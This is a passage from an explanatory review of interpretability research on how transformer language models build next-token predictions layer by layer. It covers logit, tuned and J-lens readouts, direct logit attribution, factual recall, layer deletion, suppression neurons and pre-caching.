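The study divides the model at these points into three regions, which it calls "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" by analogy with the brain. In the early region, the J-lens readout is mostly noise. In the middle region, it often contains abstract concepts that are neither the current nor the next token. In the late region, it switches to the next token.

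Several other measurements put the boundaries in about the same places:

- **Similarity between layers.** The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The pattern of similarities among these directions is fairly stable within each region and changes between regions.
- **Sharpness.** From about a third of the way through the model, a few tokens in the readout stand out clearly from the rest. This effect weakens again in the last few layers.
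- **Persistence.** In the middle region, the same token tends to stay on top across neighbouring positions in the text. Near the end, the top token changes from position to position, as you would expect of a next-token prediction.

All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the boundaries could come from the lens itself. The researchers acknowledge that early layers may contain information that the lens can't read.

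They therefore ran a test that doesn't need the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and recorded the stream at that position in every layer. As the proportions changed, the stream in early layers shifted smoothly from one country to the other. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

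This makes it likely that something changes at layer 38. But the test is about how the model interprets an input word, so it doesn't show that predictions are absent before that layer. The other lenses give the late boundary some support, because all three converge on the predicted token in the last few layers. But they have to agree at the very end, where almost nothing is left to correct.

The boundaries may also be less sharp than they appear, because the study sampled only 25 layers, which makes transitions look more abrupt. In some models the change was more gradual.

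### From many candidates to one

Results from open models suggest that a rough prediction exists almost from the start. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction at 28% to 33% of positions (the paper's introduction gives about 20%).

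The researchers then looked at how the lens's correction changes from layer to layer. For each layer, they found the directions in the stream that the correction matrix changes most and measured how much these overlap with the directions for the next layer. The overlap rises at first, stays high for a long stretch and then falls. They split each model into three phases at the two bends in this curve:

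| Phase | Share of layers | Tuned lens ranks final token first | Logit lens ranks final token first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates appear | 20% | Rises to about 35% | About 1% |
| One candidate gains on the others | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| The winner becomes readable | 21% | Keeps rising | 30–50% |

In the first phase, which the paper calls "Seeding Multiplexing", the layers spread information over more and more directions, and the final token is often among several candidates. In the middle phase, "Hoisting Overriding", the number of directions hardly changes, but the final token increasingly ranks first. In the last phase, "Focal Convergence", the layers make much larger additions, up to ten times the earlier size, along fewer directions, which turn the prediction into a form that the unembedding can read.

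The layer at which the prediction seems to appear depends heavily on the lens. In the middle phase, the tuned lens finds the final token at up to 56% of positions, while the logit lens finds it at no more than 10%. If you used only the logit lens, you would conclude that the prediction appears in the last fifth of the model.

Deeper models seem to use most of their extra layers to choose between candidates. For each additional layer in the Qwen2.5 models, the middle phase grew by about 0.9 layers and the first phase by 0.1, while the last phase did not grow. In the OLMo 2 models, the middle phase grew by about 0.6 layers.

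The evidence for the phases is correlational, as Lombardo and colleagues point out. Using the correction matrix to locate them is also problematic. The stream needs little correction near the end of the model, so the matrix's main directions may become unstable there, which alone could make the overlap fall. The rise in the logit lens's accuracy is better evidence that the last layers do something different.

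The three phases resemble the three regions in Claude, but the early parts don't match well. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the first third of the layers came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every text. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, the lens's predictions must depend on the text even at layer 1, because they are right 28% of the time there and no single token is that common. The two studies used different models, so both findings could be correct.

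### Early guesses and easy tokens

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", more than 75% of the time. Only about a third of the model's final predictions were among these ten.

About 80% of these early guesses changed by the last layer. When the top token at the first layer was outside the thousand most frequent, it almost always changed. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". The model starts with tokens that are common overall and replaces them as later layers use more of the context.

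But a tuned lens would rank common tokens first even if the stream held no prediction. It is trained to minimise the KL divergence between its output and the model's final predictions. If the stream gave it no information, the best it could do would be to output the average of those predictions, which always puts a very common token first. The logit lens, by contrast, ranks mostly rare tokens first in the early layers. This is probably noise, since nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

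To test whether their lens was biased, Gupta and colleagues cut the influence of the token "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers. They also found that the lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. The retraining result makes a simple frequency bias in the loss a less likely explanation. The matching averages are weaker evidence, because a lens whose output didn't depend on the text would match them too.

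A clearer result is that some tokens appear much earlier than others. The table gives the average layer at which each model's final prediction first ranked highest in the tuned lens readout. Both models have 32 layers.

| Token that the model predicts | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | About 5 | About 5 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 20 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | About 20 | About 20 |
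| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

Once the model has produced the first token of an answer, the remaining tokens are easier to predict. After "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The factual results cover only questions that the models answered correctly. When the models answered incorrectly, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers.

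The early figure for determiners is partly an effect of the measure. If a lens shows "the" by default, it will be right from the first layer whenever the final token is "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer after which a token stayed on top and found the same order, but a default that is never replaced also stays on top. This problem affects the factual answers less, because words like "York" aren't default guesses.

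### Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to look for the layer where a model decides on its answer, because the model has to choose from a few known tokens. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models on four-option questions and used the logit lens to rank the option letters at each layer. It defined the "hard decision layer" as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most.

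They sampled 100 questions from each of four datasets. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30% | 56% | 72% |

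Random guessing would give 25%. For each model, the layer was the same on all four datasets, apart from small shifts for Llama and Granite on the hardest one. It also stayed the same when the number of options changed.

Qwen3 4B fits the idea of a sudden decision well. The average rank of its eventual answer among the four options improved from 2.42 to 1.01 in a single layer, and accuracy barely changed afterwards. In Llama and Granite, however, accuracy rose by another 16 or 17 percentage points after the supposed decision. The definition would pick out a layer even in a model whose ranks improved gradually, so the evidence for a sudden decision is the size of the jump.

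The method compares only the option letters with each other, so a letter can score higher than the other three and still be far from the top of the full vocabulary. The logit lens also often misses information in earlier layers, so the answer may be determined before the lens can detect it. The jump could then mark the point where the answer moves into the final layer's coordinates.

The option labels matter too. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced the letters with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on another dataset, QASC, rose to only 57% at layer 25, compared with 70% for letters. By the last layer, it was 77%, slightly higher than with letters. Some of the computation around layer 25 may therefore link the chosen answer to its label.

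Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They took the residual stream vector from a question about sentiment, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. The model apparently determines the kind of answer partway through its layers.

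The tuned lens results suggest that the model first ranks all the valid options highest, usually in the first half of the layers, and then selects one. If the answer only has to be among the top few tokens, it appears well before the hard decision layer. The evidence for such a layer is weaker for ordinary text. On maths word problems, Qwen's top token tended to settle around layer 25, but the pattern was less clear than for multiple-choice questions.

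### When does the prediction stop changing?

Even after the right token ranks first, the rest of the distribution can keep changing. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, using the logit lens and news articles. It defines the saturation layer as the layer after which the top token no longer changes.

The layer at which a prediction settles can differ widely even for the same predicted token. In one text, the model's prediction of "artist" settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the".

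Lioubashevski and colleagues then looked at the tokens ranked second to fifth. On average, the top token settled first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth. They included only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers, so that enough layers remained to observe the others. They suggest that the model works through the ranks as separate tasks, and they trained a classifier to identify from the stream vector which rank was being settled. It was right 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

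However, an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights also settled its top four tokens in order, so the order must come partly from the architecture. This may be because lower-ranked tokens tend to have very similar scores, so even a small addition by a late layer can reorder them.

Some tokens become the top prediction only in the final layers. When GPT-2 copied "plasma" in nostalgebraist's repeated phrase, the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. This is surprising because the model could have copied the phrase word for word, although the logit lens may have missed an earlier sign of "plasma" in other coordinates.

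## Which parts of the model write the prediction, and which can be removed?

A lens may show that "trumpet" becomes the top prediction at layer 24, but not which attention heads or MLPs caused this. To find out, you can calculate how much each component adds to the token's score, or you can remove or replace a component and see whether the output changes. The two methods can give very different results.

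### Direct logit attribution

Each logit is a sum with one term per component, and direct logit attribution calculates these terms. If a component adds the vector c to the stream, and u is a token's column in the unembedding matrix, then

contribution to the token's logit = (u · c) / s

Here s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the vector. (The formula leaves out the normalisation's other steps.) Since s depends on the whole sum, the method fixes it at its value from the actual run.

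Researchers usually compare two tokens, as in this invented example:

| Component | Contribution to the lead of "trumpet" over "piano" |
|---|---|
| Attention head in layer 1 | +3.0 |
| Attention head in layer 6 | −2.8 |
| MLP in layer 10 | +2.0 |
| Total | +2.2 |

The head in layer 1 can look like the most important component even if removing it has little effect on the lead. Suppose the head in layer 6 reads what the layer 1 head wrote and adds most of it back with the opposite sign. Deleting the layer 1 head then lowers the lead by only 0.2, from 2.2 to 2.0, because the layer 6 head has nothing left to cancel.

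Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in a four-layer model with 512 coordinates. Nearly all of one first-layer head's output remained in the stream after the second layer, but only 12% remained after the third layer's attention. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, 91% of it stayed in the stream, so the erasure depends on the six heads reading that output.

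The researchers tested the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head favours "bottom" over "top". But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when they gave it unrelated text as input, so it can't have come from the text about the cupboard. The same change had a large effect on the contributions of other high-scoring heads.

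Across ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. The study covers only one head in one small model, so we can't tell from it how common erasure is in larger models. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which also captures a component's effects on later components.

### How a model recalls a fact

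Direct logit attribution at the last position also misses the model's computation at earlier positions. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with each word as one token, the model predicts "basketball" at "of", but much of the computation happens at "Jordan".

Attention first brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLPs there can then look up facts about the person. Neither name is enough by itself: Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but the model shouldn't conclude that someone called Michael Duncan did. The lookup therefore has to be nonlinear. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied it in Pythia 2.8B, using 1,500 athletes. The simplest mechanism they considered is a neuron that computes

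activation = max(0, "Michael" + "Jordan" − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The neuron is active only when both names are there, and it can then write "basketball" to the stream.

At "Jordan", the model hasn't yet processed the word "sport", so nothing in the text so far singles out basketball. The model also retrieves other facts there, such as Jordan's connection with Chicago. Later, at "of", attention heads use the rest of the question to fetch the relevant fact. The answer is therefore in the residual stream at "Jordan" before the model predicts it at "of".

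Much of the evidence for this sequence comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly continued with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position apparently picks up the question first and then the answer.

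They also applied the logit lens at the subject's last token. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Removing ten early MLPs in a row reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Finally, they unembedded each layer's attention output at the last position. The answer ranked first in at least one layer's attention output for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for MLP outputs. In the attention cases, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, at the subject's last token. The heads therefore select one fact from many instead of copying the top-ranked token, so a lens reading at "Jordan" could easily miss "basketball" even if a head is about to fetch it.

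Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the timing in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using countries and capitals instead of athletes. In a prompt asking for the capital of Russia, they replaced the stream vector at "Russia" with the vector from the same prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". From layer 22 onwards, the model still answered "Moscow", because later positions had already received the relevant information from "Russia".

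This test shows when the model stops depending on the vector at "Russia", but not whether that vector already contains "Moscow". The replacement also works in early layers, where the vector contains little more than the country's name. The evidence that the vector comes to contain "Moscow" is mainly from readings like those of Geva and colleagues.

In another test, Zahedi and colleagues added the unembedding direction of a different capital to the stream at the last position. When they added it at layer 7 or later, the model answered with that capital at least 90% of the time. What a component writes along an unembedding direction can therefore persist through most of the model's layers, and direct logit attribution would be a good guide in such cases. But the added vector was as long as the stream vector, so smaller additions may not persist as well.

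Not every model or fact follows this sequence closely. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall in Qwen models depends more on attention in the early layers. In all the models it tested, more of the recall took place at the token after the subject when the subject was a single token. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined facts that depend on a stated year and found that four open models used two routes. One route went through the subject's last token. In the other, the last position in the prompt read the year directly, and the MLPs at that position favoured the matching answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the contributions of the two routes added up.

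### Deleting and swapping layers

If many components contribute to the same prediction, the model may not need all of them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this by removing whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models. To remove a layer, they set its output to zero, so the stream passed through unchanged. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 8 before layer 7. They didn't retrain the models after either change.

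With a layer deleted or two layers swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it almost destroyed the models' ability to predict the next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2. Among the layers in between, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were less affected.

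The first layer probably matters so much because it completes the embedding, as the results on GPT-2's first MLP suggest. The evidence about the last layer is less consistent. In an earlier deletion test, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other layer made almost no difference.

The residual stream helps explain why the middle layers are robust. Deleting one layer of a 48-layer model removes one addition to the stream and leaves the other 47, although later layers receive a slightly different input. Lad and colleagues compare this to a vote, where losing one voter rarely changes the result. Swapping two layers does even less damage because it removes neither. If the two layers don't depend on each other's output, their order doesn't change the sum.

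But a layer that you can delete with little effect on average may still be essential for some inputs. In deletion studies, performance regularly drops most on math problems, presumably because they need several steps in the right order. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searched for the best set of layers to use on each input. The sets it found almost always included the earliest layers and most often skipped middle layers, but the skipped layers varied from input to input, especially in larger models.

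From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues infer four stages:

| Stage | Where | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Work out properties of the text | Probes become more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress |
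| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn these properties into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove leftover information and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The researchers say that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can overlap. The second stage is the most doubtful as a claim about prediction, because the evidence that the prediction makes no progress there comes from the logit lens. In other models, the tuned lens often recovers the model's final prediction from this part of the network.

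### Do later layers compute anything new?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines what the second half of a model contributes, mainly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths word problems. Around the middle of the model, the layers' additions became much smaller relative to the stream, and they stayed small until the last few layers. Many additions in the first half pointed partly against the existing stream vector, which suggests that those layers were erasing information, while additions in the second half mostly reinforced that vector.

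The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect in several places:

| What they measured | Skipping a layer in the first half | Skipping a layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the same position | Large effect | Large effect |
| What later layers compute | Large effect | Small effect |
| Predictions at later positions | Large effect | Small effect |

Layers in the second half therefore matter for the current prediction, but they mostly work independently of each other. Later positions use little of what these layers produce, so at most positions the second half of the model seems to work mainly on that position's own next token. Factual recall fits this pattern, because after a certain layer, later positions no longer depend on the vector at the subject.

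Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems make more use of the late layers, even though each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before. The average depth of the layers that mattered stayed about the same as maths problems became harder and as questions required more facts in sequence. They tested only 20 examples at each level of difficulty, so they could have missed a small effect.

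They also trained linear maps to predict the stream of Qwen2.5 14B from that of the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer about halfway through the large one. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. This is hard to reconcile with the tuned lens results for the same model family, in which nearly all the extra layers lengthened the middle phase. Linear maps may be too coarse to detect such a difference, and we can't learn much from them about the parts of the large model's stream that they fail to predict.

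*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long reasoning. The architecture doesn't seem to make this underuse inevitable, because when Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers.

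If the late layers mostly work independently, the information they need must all be in the stream at the same time, around the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues therefore suggest that the stream's width may be an important bottleneck.

### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

The late layers' work on the prediction is partly visible in individual MLP neurons. The dot products of a neuron's output weights with the columns of the unembedding matrix show which tokens it favours. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, calculated these for five copies of GPT-2 medium, which differed only in their random starting weights. They found three common types:

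- **Prediction neurons** raise the logits of a few related tokens. One example promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.
- **Suppression neurons** lower the logits of such a group. One of them suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- **Partition neurons** divide the whole vocabulary in two. For example, one promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses all others.

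Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies and in Pythia models. In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through.

Surprisingly, suppression neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, is often active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Several prediction neurons together may make the model too confident, and the suppression neurons may correct for this.

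Lad and colleagues found some evidence that such neurons work as a group. They trained probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than any that used only one, and some did better than the model's own top prediction.

Other neurons change the model's confidence without favouring any token. Suppose the logit for "trumpet" is 2 higher than the logit for "piano", which makes "trumpet" 7.4 times as likely. A neuron then adds a long vector perpendicular to both tokens' unembedding columns, which lengthens the stream vector without changing either dot product. If s doubles as a result, the difference falls to 1, and "trumpet" is 2.7 times as likely.

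Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. When they increased its activation, the probabilities became more even, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changed. Direct logit attribution holds s fixed, so it would attribute almost no effect to this neuron.

Neurons with such clear roles are probably a minority. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons in these models had a close counterpart in the other copies, and the researchers found the clearest examples among these. In the late layers, nearly all of these neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

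The last layers may also need to remove what is left of the current token. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn where to shrink the existing stream before adding a layer's output. The models learned to do this almost entirely at the last layer and scored slightly higher on four benchmarks.

### When late layers suppress the right answer

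Late corrections could also make a prediction worse. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that this happens when models count letters. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5 3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama 3.2 3B gave each number about equally often.

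Yet linear probes at the word's last token could read the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words the probes had not been trained on. They did so whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The probes were less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two positions.

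The researchers then used the logit lens to follow the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the right one. The last two layers widened it:

| Component | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | About 0 |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed. Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

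The probe results are good evidence that the count is in the stream, but the evidence for suppression is weaker. The averages include only prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so the wrong answer had to be more probable than the right one by the final layer. If the logit lens gives every number a low probability until late in the model, as it often does, the gap between the two can only appear in the last layers. It would appear there even if those layers promoted "1" and did nothing to the right answer. A probe can also detect a count that the model never uses.

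Activation patching provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers ran Qwen2.5 3B on pairs of prompts with different correct counts and copied the output of individual attention heads from the first prompt's run into the second's. Copying a helpful head's output should move the model towards the first prompt's answer. Copying the output of one head in the last layer moved the model away from that answer, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

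## What does the stream carry besides the current token and the next one?

The stream carries a lot of information besides the current token and the next one. For example, a probe can read the number of i's in "distribution" from the stream at the end of the word. Some of the additional information helps predict the next token, and some helps only at later positions.

### How later errors train earlier positions

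Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total prediction error over all positions. In "Miles Davis plays the", attention heads at "the" can read the stream at "Davis". If a different vector at "Davis" would have made "trumpet" a more likely prediction after "the", training pushes the weights towards producing that vector, even if it doesn't improve the prediction of the word right after "Davis".

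Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as a sum over pairs of positions:

gradient = sum over positions i and j ≥ i of the effect of the weights at position i on the error at position j

The model uses the same weights at every position, but the formula treats each use separately. For four tokens, the sum has four terms in which a position affects its own error and six in which it affects a later position's error. For 1,000 tokens, it has 1,000 and 499,500, although many of the effects on later positions may be tiny.

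Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for why information appears in the stream before the model needs it. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some features because they help with later predictions, even though they don't help with the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token happen to be the ones that are useful at later positions. At "Davis", for instance, information that the text is about a jazz musician may help predict both the next word and, later, "trumpet".

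To separate the two, they used what they call myopic training, which leaves out the terms for later errors. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but those positions aren't trained to be useful to later ones. If it predicts much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching matters.

They first tried this on an artificial task. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on or off. It has to output

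- x_n if the switch is off
- sin(10 x_(n−1)) + sin(10 x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10 x_(n−10)) if the switch is on

Position n never needs sin(10 x_n) for its own output. But if a two-layer model calculates it there in the first layer anyway, the second layer at later positions only has to add up ten stored values. Otherwise, the second layer has to calculate ten sines at once, which is much harder for a small network. The table gives the error, adjusted for how often the switch is on:

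| Switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| Always | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little. The ordinary models stored the sine, and linear probes could read it after the first layer. This happened even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, about 90% of the stored values are not needed at any later position.

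On real text, small models like GPT-2 showed much less pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Pre-caching became more important as models grew and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which is small by current standards. However, a small gap shows only that a model can do without pre-caching, so an ordinary model may still do some.

### Features with no use at their own position

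Weight sharing can also put information into the stream. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at some positions can also appear at others where it has no use. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing.

They studied it in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models represent the state of the board, including squares that make no difference to which moves are legal next. The researchers trained the model twice on the same data in the same order. In the second run, they split each weight update by its source and measured how far each part moved the representation of a square towards its final form. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

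| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the same position | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Errors at later positions that read this one | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, errors in later predictions had a small positive influence, and circuit sharing apparently had a larger one. Some of what a stream vector holds may therefore help neither the current prediction nor later ones.

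### Passing information along

The stream can also carry information about tokens that the model can no longer attend to. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a secret code, some filler text and then a question about the code. The models kept attention keys and values for only the latest 512 positions, so they eventually could no longer attend to the code. They could then answer only if later positions had picked up the code and passed it on.

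In one test, the last nine tokens of the prompt, nearly the whole question, came too late to read the code directly. Muse Glimmer 30B still chose the right code from four options 96% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 89% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was right 56% of the time, and two small Qwen2.5 models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Mistral and Muse Glimmer have layers that can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. In these layers, older information can reach a position only through the positions in between, so prediction errors at later positions would train the model to pass that information along. This would explain the result, but five models are too few to establish that explanation.

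### Tokens further ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the stream at one position carries information about tokens beyond the next one. A single stream vector from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was enough to predict the model's later output tokens with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. A vector that encodes "York" as the next token also makes "City" easy to predict, so this result doesn't show that the model plans ahead.

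*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a rhyme to give better evidence of planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the stream, the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so changing the planned last word also changed the word before it.

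The Claude study also measured several other kinds of content:

| Content | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The model silently counts the characters in a 40-character line | At the end of the line, the J-lens shows "forty", with 39, 41 and 43 nearby |
| Syntax | A sentence in the past tense | It moves a probe for tense by about six standard deviations |
| Topic | A list that so far contains only "shark" | The J-lens shows "whale", "fish" and "ocean" |
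| Attributes of an entity | Questions about a country's capital, language or continent | Replacing the country in the stream with another changes the answer to match in 42 of 48 trials |
| Intermediate steps | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | The J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 as the layers go by |

### The J-space

Most of these results involve what the study calls the J-space, which is the set of vectors you can build from a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, without negative weights. The J-lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The number used is limited because there are more tokens than coordinates, so a sum of enough directions could produce practically any vector.

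Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0), the direction for "web" is (0.6, 0.8), and the J-space allows only one direction at a time. The stream vector (2, 0.5) is closest to the "spider" direction, so its J-space part is (2, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.5). The J-space part accounts for 4 / 4.25, or 94%, of the vector's squared length.

In Claude, the share is much smaller. The researchers added J-lens directions one by one until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 directions. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

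Those 25 directions don't represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared near the top of the J-lens readout at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list contained 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, before the model had read most of them. The model apparently represents the category through the words that belong to it. When a list of animals switched to colours, one colour word displaced most of the animals.

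The J-space can also hold content unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first in a range of layers, before switching to the next token, "edly". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven".

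Such words almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention the concept or calculation. But mentioning it worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model controls what it represents. The experiment does show that the model can calculate something it doesn't output. Holding a concept and solving a problem can also compete. The answer to the problem reached the top of the readout in 95% of trials when the model had only the problem, but in 72% when it also had to hold a concept.

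### Changing an unspoken step

A lens can show "spider" even when the model isn't using that concept. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped concepts in the stream. If the stream has a coefficient of 5 along the "spider" direction and 1 along the "ant" direction, a swap makes them 1 and 5 and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

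If the model solves the arithmetic problem in steps, the effect of inserting a number should depend on the step where you insert it. Replacing 42 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Simply pushing the model towards a certain number couldn't explain both results.

Swapping the 4 or the 17 in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to do the first addition elsewhere in the stream.

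### A small part with a large effect

To compare the J-space with the rest of the stream, the researchers needed to represent concepts without the J-lens. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the stream just before it responded, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a remainder and a J-space part, which was built from 16 J-lens directions and accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

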